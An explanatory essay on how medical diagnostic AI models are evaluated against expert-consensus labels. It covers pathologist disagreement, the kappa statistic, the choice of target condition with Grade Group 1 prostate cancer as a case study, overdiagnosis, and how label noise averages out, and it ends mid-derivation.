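# When an AI model's diagnoses differ from the expert consensus used to label its data

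## Where diagnostic labels come from and what a disagreement can mean

A diagnostic AI model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, often an image such as a chest X-ray or a scanned slice of tissue, and returns a diagnosis. Developers usually give the program thousands of past cases with the diagnosis doctors made in each, rather than writing the rules of diagnosis themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers come close to the doctors'. The doctors are usually specialists, either radiologists, who read scans, or pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. Developers usually also test the model against these doctors' diagnoses.

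Scoring a model against specialists' labels works well only as long as the specialists are right. A model that finds a cancer they overlooked, or draws the border of a disease in a better place than they do, loses the same point as a model that is plainly mistaken. Somebody has to tell these situations apart by other means, because the score is the same in each.

### How developers train and score a model

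The diagnosis attached to a case in the data is its label. Developers divide the labelled cases into groups, including a training set and a test set. For each training case, the model makes a prediction, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. This process repeats many thousands of times. Developers leave the test set out of it because a model can memorise cases it has already seen, so they need its answers on unseen cases to judge how well it will diagnose new patients.

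Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues (2025) split their data in a typical way in *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*. They used 350 slides from 43 patients to build a model that finds tumour cells in stomach tissue from people with an inherited form of gastric cancer. They used 80% of the slides from two Dutch centres to develop the model and kept 20% as an internal test set. Slides from a hospital in Porto formed an external test set, used to check whether the model still works on tissue cut and stained by another laboratory. No patient appeared in more than one set.

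Two common measures of a test are sensitivity, the share of cases with the disease that the model flags, and specificity, the share of cases without the disease that it clears. Suppose a panel of pathologists has labelled 1,000 biopsies, 100 as cancer and 900 as benign. The model flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 855 of the 900, so its specificity is 95%. The 10 cancers it missed and its 45 false alarms make up 55 disputed cases, on which the model and the experts give different diagnoses. Together, the two measures count all 55 as the model's errors.

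### Why guidance prefers "reference standard" to "ground truth"

The panel's labels in that example are substitutes for the truth. Medical researchers call the disease or state that a diagnosis should identify, such as invasive breast cancer, the target condition. The reference standard is the best available procedure for deciding whether a patient has it. That procedure may be an operation, a laboratory assay or, very often in imaging and pathology, the opinion of experts. An expert consensus is a label that several experts produce together, by voting, by discussion or by letting a senior colleague settle their differences.

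Papers on machine learning tend to call these labels "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) advise against the phrase in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a reporting guideline that 72 specialists helped to revise. The phrase comes from meteorology, where it means an observation made on the ground rather than by remote sensing. It suggests that someone has checked directly, but in medicine the label may itself be uncertain. Tejani and colleagues also drop "gold standard", and they warn against "validation", which a doctor may take to mean a check against what is true.

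A model's agreement with the reference standard is its apparent accuracy. If the standard is imperfect, this can differ from the model's accuracy about the target condition, and working out how takes some arithmetic. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) gives the example of a model for bone marrow samples that scores 94% against expert labels, which does not mean that it matches clinical reality 94% of the time. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) is stricter. It says that researchers should report only agreement, and not use the words accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, if the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard.

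Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues (2023) argue in *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees* that there may be no more reliable standard than expert opinion for diagnosis from tissue. They say this is partly because pathologists write the classifications of disease for other pathologists to use, so the criteria mention only cells and structures that a pathologist can be expected to recognise. If "atypical" means "meets criteria that trained people apply by eye", then trained people are the natural judges. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether the criteria identify the patients who will become ill.

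The difficulty also arises outside microscopy. In endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, doctors have historically treated surgery, with or without examination of the tissue, as the diagnostic standard. *The problem with the 'truth'* points out that both have known limits, so a developer training a model on MRI scans must first decide what to treat as the correct diagnosis.

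### How far experts differ

Two large studies led by the physician Joann Elmore measured how often pathologists agree. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues recruited 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case, for a total of 6,900 readings. Their diagnoses fell into four categories: benign; atypia, an abnormal pattern of growth short of cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells remain inside the milk ducts; and invasive cancer. To set the reference standard, three internationally recognised breast pathologists each read every case alone, then held four full-day meetings to resolve their differences.

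Overall, 75.3% of the readings matched the panel's final diagnosis. The rate depended heavily on the category:

| Panel's final diagnosis | Matching readings, 115 pathologists | Matching first readings, the panel's own members |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

One can score these pathologists against the panel as developers score a model. Treating every diagnosis more serious than benign as positive, one can calculate from the study's counts that the pathologists had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 87%.

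The participants' column probably understates everyday agreement, because the researchers deliberately chose many more cases of atypia and DCIS than a pathologist usually sees, and the readers could not ask for further slides, special stains or a colleague's view. The panel's column overstates agreement, because it compares three people with a consensus they formed themselves. They had agreed unanimously on only 180 of the 240 cases before they met. Elmore and colleagues add that no evidence shows the panel's classifications predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do. This matters for training AI models, because some are built on labels of this kind. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* used 428 labelled regions of tissue from a consensus that three experienced pathologists reached in the same way on 240 digitised breast biopsies.

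Skin biopsies proved harder to diagnose than breast biopsies. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 pathologists to read biopsies of pigmented skin lesions and sorted the answers into five classes, from the ordinary mole (class I) to the thicker invasive melanoma (class V). Agreement with a panel of three experts was 92% for class I, 25% for class II, 40% for class III, 43% for class IV and 72% for class V. The researchers then tried two other reference standards, the most common answer among the 74 participants with specialist training or certification and the most common answer among all 187. More than 40% of readings in classes II to IV still disagreed with each standard.

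At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides without knowing they had seen them before. They chose the same class as before 67% of the time overall, and 35% of the time for lesions they had first put in class II (moderately abnormal moles).

The counts from this study also show the direction of the disagreements, which can't be seen in the percentages. When pathologists departed from their own earlier reading, they moved up the scale 930 times and down it 764 times. When they departed from the panel, they usually chose a less serious class. Of the 1,342 readings of lesions that the panel had put in class II, 843 were class I and 168 were more serious than class II. For class III, which includes melanoma that has not yet invaded, 1,215 readings were below the panel's and 124 were above. Random carelessness is unlikely to produce such an imbalance. Many of these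 pathologists seem to have needed more evidence than the panel did before they called a lesion dangerous, but the counts don't show whether they overlooked features or saw them and gave them less weight.

Raw agreement has a weakness of its own: two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Kappa, a statistic for agreement, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which readers agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

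κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two readers, and Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups. In the skin study, any two pathologists who read the same slide chose the same class 55% of the time. Across all the pairings, the five classes received 29%, 13%, 22%, 16% and 21% of the readings. Two people who assigned classes at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.29² + 0.13² + 0.22² + 0.16² + 0.21², or about 0.22. Kappa is therefore (0.55 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.42, which means the pathologists' agreement was a little over two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

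Correcting for chance agreement matters most where one diagnosis dominates. In the US health plan that Elmore and colleagues used to represent ordinary practice, 83% of such biopsies belonged to class I. Two readers assigning classes at random in that plan's proportions would agree about 70% of the time, so 80% agreement there would mean much less than it seems to.

Pathologists with more expertise disagree less, but they still disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists with a median of 34 years in practice read 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where the panel was unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases. The pathologists had no special stains to consult,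 which may have reduced their agreement.

In 720 cases, at least five of the panel's eight pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, which became the label. In the remaining 72, the most experienced member decided alone. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than any of the other seven. The reference standard for the hardest tenth of the dataset, which the researchers offer for training AI, therefore reflects one person's leaning, and anyone who receives only the final labels cannot see this. Gitau objects to majority voting for a similar reason, that it gives a borderline case a definite label and leaves no record that the case was borderline.

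Experts also disagreed about single cells in the gastric cancer project. Lomans and colleagues asked five pathologists to mark every tumour cell in 19 images and sort the cells into three types. They compared the pathologists in pairs using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is twice the number of marks two people share divided by the total number they made. The mean was 0.74 for finding a tumour cell of any type but only 0.42 when the type also had to match. The pathologists agreed fairly well on typical signet ring cells, in which a droplet of mucus pushes the nucleus to the edge (0.70), but poorly on atypical ones (0.34) and on the other tumour cells (0.23). The model's mean score against the same five pathologists was 0.49, so it agreed with them better than they agreed with one another. This suggests that it reproduces well what their judgements have in common. It doesn't show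 that the model was right more often, because no cell was checked independently.

Even one reader's labels can depend on how researchers collect them. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, reanalysed data in which five readers had marked cell nuclei twice, first unaided and then with an algorithm's suggestions. Olayinka compared both sets of marks with the fixed output of a separate AI system. Overall agreement with the AI was 55% in both rounds, but in 19.6% of the 5,188 reader-nucleus pairs, the reader agreed with the AI in one round and disagreed in the other. Because the unaided round came first, practice may explain some of these changes.

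### Four things a disputed case can be

The score counts each of the 55 disputed cases in the invented test set as a mistake by the model, but since experts' diagnoses vary, some of them surely are not. There are four possibilities, which call for different remedies.

The experts may use the same category as the model but have misapplied it in one case. Suppose the panel labels a biopsy DCIS and the model returns invasive cancer, because a dozen cancer cells lie outside the duct wall in a corner of the slide that nobody studied closely. The panel members would change the label immediately if they were shown that corner. Something very similar happened in the 2015 breast study, where two of the three panel members at first missed a tiny focus of invasion that the group then confirmed at a meeting.

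The disagreement may instead come from an error in the model's output. Suppose the biopsy needle dragged a few cells out of a duct and into the surrounding tissue, and the model classifies the sample as invasive. The pathologists recognise the needle's track and keep their label, and the model's developers should accept the correction. Here too, the pathologists and developers mean the same thing by "invasive".

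A systematic expert error is much harder to catch because the experts all make it. For example, an uncommon tumour might have small, scattered cells that look like ordinary inflammation. If every panel member learned from the same atlas, and the atlas does not show this tumour, the panel would label every such biopsy benign. A model might detect a difference in the nuclei and keep flagging these biopsies, but a fourth pathologist with the same training would only repeat the panel's label. A chemical stain that colours tumour cells would expose the error, and the panel would have to accept the result because these patients have cancer by the panel's own definition.

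The last possibility is that the model uses the same two names as the panel for different categories. Suppose the panel separates atypia from DCIS by extent, so that abnormal cells must fill at least two ducts before a lesion counts as DCIS. The model instead consistently labels a lesion DCIS when the tissue around the duct has a certain altered texture, however small the lesion is. Even if the panel measured the texture and the model's developers counted the ducts, they would still disagree, because they are grouping the same facts by different rules. Another stain or a second look at the slide could not settle the disagreement.

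Human experts already disagree with one another in this way. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* recounts a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called abnormal moles. The same article reports that specialists in skin pathology tend to call certain borderline lesions thin melanomas, while general surgical pathologists tend to call them moles. The article presents both findings as signs that the definition of melanoma has become too broad. That may be correct, but the findings alone would fit equally well if pathologists had learned to recognise early cancers.

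A single disputed case seldom shows whether the cause is a slip by the experts, a slip by the model, a systematic expert error or a difference in categories. A pattern across many cases is more informative. Slips by the experts should be scattered, and a careful second reading should remove many of them. Slips by the model may be scattered too, or may cluster around an awkward feature such as a needle track. Systematic expert errors and different categories both produce disagreements that cluster in one sort of lesion and go in the same direction, as the skin pathologists' departures from their panel did. Telling these two apart requires defining the target condition precisely enough that a further test could prove the experts wrong about it. If such a test is conceivable, the experts may be wrong; otherwise, the dispute is about where to draw the category.

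People disagree about whether a model can ever be right in a dispute of that sort. Gonzalez and colleagues hold that information invisible to pathologists is irrelevant to classifying a slide by its visible structure, even if it predicts the patient's future very well, because the criteria do not mention it. In their view, a model that uses another rule has failed at the task it was set. The obvious reply is that patients have biopsies so that a doctor can decide whether to operate, treat or wait, so there is a case for replacing the old rule with one that sorts patients better for that decision. But sorting consistently does not show that a model's rule is a good one, because a model could sort just as consistently by the make of the scanner.

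Anyone judging a disagreement between a model and an expert consensus therefore has to find out which of these four things has happened. If the model follows a rule of its own, they also have to find out whether that rule serves the purpose of the diagnosis better than the experts' rule does. This is especially hard for early cancer, which has no gold standard for diagnosis. If they get it wrong, developers may train a real discovery out of the model, or a hospital may start treating people based on a quirk of its software.

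## Deciding what the diagnosis is meant to capture

Whether a model's rule sorts patients better than the experts' rule depends on what the sorting is for. Imagine 200 prostate biopsies, of which a panel of pathologists calls 100 cancer. Suppose that 20 of those 100 tumours, and none of the other lesions, would one day make the patient ill. Model A flags 95 of the panel's cancers, including 19 of the 20 dangerous ones, and nothing else. Model B flags only 30 of the panel's cancers, including all 20 dangerous ones, and nothing else. If the target condition is "what the panel calls cancer", A classifies 195 biopsies correctly and B classifies 130 correctly. If it is "a tumour that will cause illness", A classifies 123 correctly and B classifies 190 correctly.

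Both scorings use the same models and slides, so "A is more accurate than B" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the target condition. The four serious candidates are what trained experts agree to call the disease, an underlying biological cause, what will happen to the patient, and who benefits from treatment.

### Four candidates for the target condition

There is a strong practical case for using expert agreement. A laboratory can supply it for nearly every patient within days, and much of the evidence about treatment depends on it. Drug trials enrol people whom pathologists have diagnosed, so evidence that a drug works in invasive breast cancer shows that it works in people who receive that diagnosis from pathologists. If the diagnosis is given to different people, the evidence may not apply to them.

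Gitau also argues on philosophical grounds that a correct label is one that coheres with a professional standard, rather than one that matches a reality independent of it. The argument draws on Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist who argued in 1935 that scientific facts arise within "thought collectives", communities that share training, instruments and standards. In Gitau's application to bone marrow samples, two blood specialists who disagree about whether something is a plasma cell may be using slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down, so neither is simply wrong.

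Expert consensus changes over time. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviews four studies in which pathologists re-read old prostate slides. In the most recent study, current criteria gave 66% of cases a higher grade than the original diagnosis of 1985–1995, and 3% a lower one. A model that reproduced the old grades perfectly would score badly against the new ones, although the tumours are the same. If a grade were right simply because it fitted what experts accepted at the time, both sets of grades would be right for their time and neither could be an improvement. But pathologists revise their criteria partly because of how patients have fared.

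A diagnosis can be meant to capture the biological cause of a condition, which does not depend on who is looking. The cause can explain the symptoms and sometimes helps doctors choose a drug. For example, lung tumours with certain mutations in the gene EGFR often respond to drugs that block its protein, even though two such tumours may look quite different under the microscope. Pathologists already define several classes of brain tumour partly by their genes. But biological changes often come in degrees or occur in people who never fall ill, and for many conditions nobody knows the cause.

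A diagnosis that predicts what will happen to the patient is closer to what people want when they see a doctor. Overdiagnosis means detecting a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient, and it counts as an error only if the diagnosis is meant to predict outcomes. By the standard of expert agreement, such a diagnosis is correct. But outcomes take years to observe, and treatment changes them. They also depend on things outside the tumour. A slow-growing tumour might kill a man of 50 but never harm a man of 85 who dies of heart disease first, so two identical slides could need different labels.

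Treatment benefit matches the decision that the doctor has to make. In its simplest form it is a difference between two risks:

benefit = P(harm if untreated) − P(harm if treated).

Suppose one tumour carries a 2% risk of death with or without treatment, another carries a 20% risk that treatment cuts to 5%, and a third carries a 60% risk that treatment cuts only to 58%. A model built to predict death would rank the 60% tumour as the most important to find, whereas one built to predict benefit from treatment would put the 20% tumour first, because treatment saves 15 people in every 100. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so researchers have to estimate the benefit from groups, preferably in randomised trials. The benefit also depends on the treatments available, so a new drug could make the 60% tumour the most important to find even if the tumour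 itself hadn't changed.

### One prostate tumour under the four targets

The lowest grade of prostate cancer shows how much these targets can differ. Pathologists grade prostate tumours from 1 to 5 by how much the glands have lost their normal structure. Grade Group 1, which older reports call Gleason 6, is the mildest. Suppose a 65-year-old man has a needle biopsy, and the pathologist finds only a Grade Group 1 tumour.

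Most of the relevant facts are in CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a ‘noncancer’ nomenclature change* (2025), a discussion between the pathologists Ming Zhou and Rajal Shah. *When is prostate cancer really cancer?* (Cooperberg, Braun and colleagues, 2024) adds genetic findings from an international symposium.

| Target condition | Evidence about Grade Group 1 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
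| What experts agree to call cancer | The glands infiltrate nearby tissue and lack their basal cells; single cells look like those of high-grade cancer | Cancer |
| Biological cause | It shares gene fusions and other changes with higher grades, but some changes typical of cancer also occur in tissue that looks normal | Cancer, or one stretch of a continuum without a clear border |
| What will happen to the patient | Tumours of purely this grade do not spread; after a low-risk biopsy diagnosis, about 1–2% of men die of prostate cancer within 15 years | Harmless, unless the needle missed something worse |
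| Who benefits from treatment | The 15-year death rate is about the same with monitoring, surgery or radiation | No reason to operate now, but a reason to keep watching |

Shah cites a study of more than 14,000 men whose removed prostates contained only Grade Group 1 tumour. None died of the disease and none had cancer in the lymph nodes. The absence of deaths is limited evidence that these tumours were harmless, because surgeons had removed them. The clear lymph nodes are better evidence, since a tumour able to spread would sometimes have done so before the operation.

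Studies of men who postponed treatment come closer to showing how an untreated tumour behaves. Semsarian and colleagues describe 1,818 men at Johns Hopkins with low-risk or very low-risk tumours who chose active surveillance, meaning regular tests and repeat biopsies. Over 15 years the rate of spread or death from prostate cancer was 0.1%. But 52% of the men had moved on to treatment by then, so the figure reflects the results of monitoring and some treatment rather than the course of untreated disease.

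Autopsies avoid that problem. The same review reports that pathologists find undetected prostate cancer in about 5% of men who die before 30 and 59% of those who die after 79. These figures cover all grades and show how many men live with such a tumour and die of something else. Cooperberg and colleagues suggest that Grade Group 1 is so common in older men that it may be a normal part of ageing, but they insist that it still needs monitoring.

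Psychiatrists have long had to weigh conflicting evidence of this kind, because most of their diagnoses have no laboratory test. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed that a psychiatric diagnosis should be validated by five kinds of evidence together: clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up and family studies. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes how Kenneth Kendler expanded the scheme in 1980 into eight "validators". Four use evidence from before the diagnosis, such as illness in the family, and one uses evidence from the time of diagnosis. The other three use evidence from afterwards: whether the diagnosis stays the same, what else happens to the patient, and how the patient responds to treatment.

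The scheme helps anyone judging a model without a gold standard. If family history, laboratory findings and later course identify the same group of patients, the group is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. For Grade Group 1 prostate tumours, however, the evidence from the time of diagnosis favours calling them cancer, while follow-up and response to treatment favour calling them harmless. Another validator would not settle this, because someone would still have to decide which evidence counts for more, and that depends on what they want to use the diagnosis for.

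### The dispute over the word "cancer"

Some doctors want to stop calling such tumours cancer. Burke (2022), in *Gleason 6 prostate cancer*, traces the debate to proposals such as one from the surgeon Laura Esserman and her colleagues, who suggested the term "indolent lesions of epithelial origin". Their reason is the treatment that can follow the diagnosis. Zhou says that about 40% of patients with a low-risk cancer choose immediate surgery or radiation, which can leave them incontinent or impotent and, on the figures above, rarely lengthens their lives.

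Zhou and Shah disagree less than their roles in the debate suggest. Zhou, who supports a new name, accepts that Grade Group 1 is cancer under the microscope. He would call it a "prostatic neoplasm" to give patients time to think, and would still report its grade. Shah, who opposes renaming it on biopsies, would accept a non-cancer name once a pathologist has examined the whole removed prostate. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can infer from a needle sample.

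The evidence on that point favours caution. Shah, Paner and colleagues (2025) state in *Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology white paper* that pathologists cannot reliably recognise a harmless tumour on a needle biopsy. HealthDay's *About one in six men with grade group 1 prostate cancer* (2025) reports a study of 117,162 men with grade group 1 cancer, in which 12% had intermediate-risk disease and 4% had high-risk disease once the researchers took other clinical features into account. Bashir Al Hussein, one of the study's senior authors, told Allerton (2025) in *Should Grade Group 1 Be Called Cancer?* that it would therefore be a problem to suggest to these men that they do not have cancer. His objection is strong if a new name means that men are no longer monitored, but weaker against Zhou's proposal, which keeps them under observation.

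In a survey of the Genitourinary Pathology Society, cited by CAP Today, 82% of 196 respondents opposed removing the word, and 74% feared that colleagues would start giving borderline tumours a higher grade to avoid being sued for missing a cancer. If they are right, a new name would change the labels that developers use to train the next AI models, even though the tumours would look the same.

The latest argument for renaming is mainly about how patients would behave. UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?* describes a mathematical model of what would happen if American doctors called Grade Group 1 precancerous. More men would accept screening, which would prevent about 2,835 prostate cancer deaths a year, but some would neglect their monitoring, which would cause about 452. These numbers depend on guesses about how people would react, though the researchers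 still found a net benefit when they assumed a much smaller rise in screening. According to JAMA Network's *Prostate cancer mortality after relabeling low-grade prostate cancer as precancerous*, defenders of the old name should now argue either that screening would barely change or that other harms outweigh the lives saved.

That may be a good reason to change the name, but it cannot show whether an AI model has classified a biopsy correctly. Two hospitals could agree exactly on which tumours are dangerous and still use different names in their reports. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the 50 specialists at the symposium reached no final conclusion about the name.

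### Adamson and Welch on the missing gold standard

Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, a longtime researcher on screening, drew a general warning about AI from cases like this one in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019). They start with the pathologists' labels. Early cancer lacks a "histopathological gold standard", as Adamson puts it in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* (Riboldi, 2020). The patient needs to know what the tissue will do later, but a pathologist sees it at only one moment. The labels don't contain that information, so more computing power cannot extract it from them.

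*Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, in the Miami Herald, explains how AI could worsen overdiagnosis in breast screening. A model finds subtler abnormalities on mammograms, so doctors order more biopsies. Pathologists must then judge smaller and more doubtful lesions, and some of those they call cancer would have stayed harmless. If the model is scored on its agreement with the pathologists, it could get a perfect score despite this harm.

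Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel read every biopsy used for training, and that developers train models on three categories: all agree that it is cancer, all agree that it is not, and the panel disagrees. Doctors could then consider gentler treatment for lesions the panel disagreed about. They also think a patient with an early cancer should be more hopeful if the pathologists disagreed about it.

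This would preserve information that a majority vote discards, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the size of the middle category depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a certain kind of lesion cancer. Three pathologists would disagree on about 27% of such lesions, eight on about 57%, and eighteen on about 85%. A model trained on the three categories would therefore learn about the panel as well as the disease.

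The other, more serious weakness is that experts can agree completely on the diagnosis of a lesion that will do no harm. Zhou and Shah both say that Grade Group 1 prostate tumours are cancer under the microscope, so a panel of people like them would put a clear example in the "all agree that it is cancer" category. Yet these tumours are among the best-known examples of overdiagnosis. Disagreement among pathologists shows which cases are hard to classify, but these may not be the ones that are safe to leave alone.

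The argument about labels also changes when a model learns from genetic labels instead of a pathologist's diagnosis. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes a model that predicts from lung cancer slides whether six genes carry mutations. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random mutated case above a random unmutated one, was between 0.73 and 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5. A laboratory can check these labels by sequencing the tumour, which gives something close to a gold standard for mutations, but not for whether a tumour is dangerous. Harmless prostate tumours share many genetic changes with dangerous ones, so a model could identify these changes perfectly and still add to overdiagnosis.

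Other models learn from patients' survival, which is much closer to what Adamson and Welch want. In work described in *Artificial Intelligence & Tissue Biomarkers*, researchers measured 9,879 features on 2,186 lung cancer slides and used them to separate patients with early tumours who lived longer from those who died sooner. The dates of death did not depend on a pathologist's opinion, but pathologists did decide who entered the data, because every patient in it already had a cancer diagnosis. Such a model can learn which diagnosed cancers turn out worse, but because nearly all diagnosed patients receive treatment, it cannot learn from the same data whether a tiny lesion found by screening would have stayed harmless without treatment.

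Adamson and Welch are right about models trained on pathologists' labels, but their claim is too broad if they mean all machine learning. Following people whose lesions doctors left alone would supply the missing information, but such data are scarce. Adamson and Welch's warning about the number of biopsies does not depend on the labels, because any sensitive and cheap detector can lead doctors to biopsy more people unless they use it to decide who doesn't need one.

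### Two groups of lung pathologists

If experts disagree in a consistent way, developers can also train a separate model for each school of opinion. Lami, Bychkov and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming the Interobserver Variability in Lung Adenocarcinoma Subtyping*, did preliminary work for this on a common form of lung cancer that grows in several patterns, some with a worse outlook than others. They cut slides from 12 patients into 4,702 squares of one square millimetre and asked 17 expert lung pathologists and one trainee to name the pattern in each. All 18 agreed on 1,742 squares, but they judged 1,520 of these to contain no cancer cells.

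The researchers then had a computer group the pathologists by the similarity of their answers. Ten fell into one group and five into another, and three fitted neither. For each group, the researchers collected the squares on which at least 60% of its members agreed. *Standardized Classification of Lung Adenocarcinoma Subtypes and Improvement of Grading Assessment* (2023) describes two models trained on consensus images from these pathologists and tested on 133 patients. Both sorted the patients into three grades with clearly different survival (P = 0.0017 and P = 0.0003). The Digital Pathology Association's *Human and AI Collaboration to Embrace Diagnostic Diversity and Redefine Ground Truth* (2025), an abstract for a conference talk, confirms that each model was trained on a different group's consensus. It concludes that many cases may have no single correct diagnosis and that "ground truth"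 should be free to evolve.

The two groups were barely distinct, so this does not prove that two thought collectives in Fleck's sense can both be right. Lami and colleagues found a kappa of 0.588 within the larger group, 0.563 within the smaller, and 0.585 for all 18 people together. Where both groups had a consensus, they gave the same label to 3,312 of 3,529 squares, or 94%. Most of the difference came from one patient, whose tumour the larger group called invasive mucinous and the smaller group called micropapillary or another type. The two models also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.926. If two nearly identical classifications both predict survival, it is probably because of what they have in common.

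In any case, the survival data could hardly have helped choose between the groups. When Lami and colleagues compared the pathologists' own diagnoses with survival, also in 133 patients, they first excluded cases classed as invasive mucinous, the diagnosis on which the groups mainly disagreed. To find out which group's boundary is better, researchers would have to follow patients whom the two groups classify differently, and this study had very few.

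The choice of group still has practical effects. In the conference abstract, five pathologists read 99 cases before and after seeing the models' answers. The beginner's agreement with the AI rose from a kappa of 0.547 to 0.923, but this doesn't show that the beginner's diagnoses improved. A developer who picks one group's labels without much thought may teach that group's habits to new pathologists.

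### Correcting a standard with an instrument calibrated on it

A model trained on experts' labels need not stay bound to the experts' standard. In *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang uses the history of the thermometer to show how an instrument can come to correct the standard that first made people trust it. People first judged heat by touch. They came to trust early thermoscopes, in which a liquid rose or fell without a numbered scale, because these agreed with touch in obvious cases, such as boiling water and snow. People could then use thermoscopes to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the liquid in the thermoscope stands at the same height. Better scales and materials later produced thermometers, which people used to correct thermoscopes.

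Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* gives his definition, in which people create each stage of knowledge by building on the one before, to serve "certain epistemic goals". *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* adds that the concept of temperature changed along with the instruments. Yet people who trusted thermometers over their hands were still talking about heat, and they understood it better. In the same way, a model that departs from its labels can still be diagnosing the same condition.

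Pathologists learned to recognise prostate cancer largely from men who were already ill. In the late 1980s, widespread use of the PSA blood test began to reveal many small tumours that looked the same but were in men who felt well. Researchers used the pathologists' category to choose which men to follow, and the results changed what the lowest grade means for a patient.

*AI Algorithm for Lung Adenocarcinoma Pattern Quantification (PATQUANT)* describes a similar approach using AI. The researchers trained a model on growth patterns marked by expert pathologists. They then used its measurements in 1,120 patients to compare existing grading systems and propose two new ones, based on how well they predicted patients' outcomes. The grades still relied on the experts' categories of growth pattern, but the outcomes helped set the boundaries between grades.

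The comparison with thermometers is limited because instrument makers could compare devices filled with different liquids, whereas two models that learned from much the same labels may share the same mistakes. An instrument that replaces human judgement can also miss some of what that judgement captured. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* warns that more objective measures might lead psychiatrists to neglect parts of a patient's conscious experience. Similarly, a tumour classification that researchers correct using only survival would not account for pain or postoperative incontinence.

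Under Chang's account, too, people have to choose a target. Lecture notes from NYU quote his view that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", because nobody can directly measure how far they are from it. People have to judge improvement by something they can check, such as consistency or successful prediction, and say which of these they want.

### What to write down before looking at the results

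Evaluators should choose the target before anyone sees how the model performed. An evaluator who tests a useless model against all four targets, with a 5% chance of a false success on each, has about a 19% chance of at least one success if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95⁴). Leaving the choice until later also lets defenders of the experts respond to evidence that the experts' labels predict outcomes badly by saying the labels were never meant to predict outcomes.

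A hospital that wants to know whether a model can tell which Grade Group 1 tumours are dangerous might write: "Among men whose needle biopsy shows only Grade Group 1, the model should identify those whose cancer will spread or kill them within 15 years of starting active surveillance." This sentence specifies the patients, the type of sample, the outcome, the period and the treatment policy. The hospital should add how it will count men who switch to surgery or die of something else, and how many needless operations it would accept to prevent one death. It can then treat the pathologists' grade as another prediction and use the outcomes to check whether it is better or worse than the model's.

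A laboratory that only wants to save its pathologists time might instead write that the model should give the grade its panel would give. That is a reasonable aim, and the laboratory can test it within weeks. But every disagreement with the panel then counts as an error, and the laboratory cannot later use survival data to argue that the model was right and the panel wrong.

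## How a model can become more accurate than its labels

A hospital that scores a model against patients' outcomes may find the model more accurate than the pathologists, even though it was trained to reproduce their diagnoses, including the wrong ones. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Who Said What* that a model can make far fewer errors than its labels contain. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing many of the correct labels with wrong ones. The network misread 1.01% of new images when every training label was correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

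The researchers picked those wrong labels at random, so the errors had nothing to do with what the images looked like. Experts' mistakes often do depend on what the image looks like, and this matters more than how many mistakes they make.

### Random errors average out

Training pushes a model towards the average label of cases that look alike. Suppose that 90% of the biopsies with a certain appearance are cancer, and that the pathologists get a random 20% of labels wrong in either direction. If cancer counts as 1 and benign as 0, the average label for this appearance is

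0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Perfect labels would have given 0.9. Both numbers are above one half, so a model that calls anything above one half cancer gives the same answer either way. More generally, if *p* is the true chance of disease and *f* the share of labels flipped, the average label is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = ½ + (1 − 2*f*)(*p* − ½).

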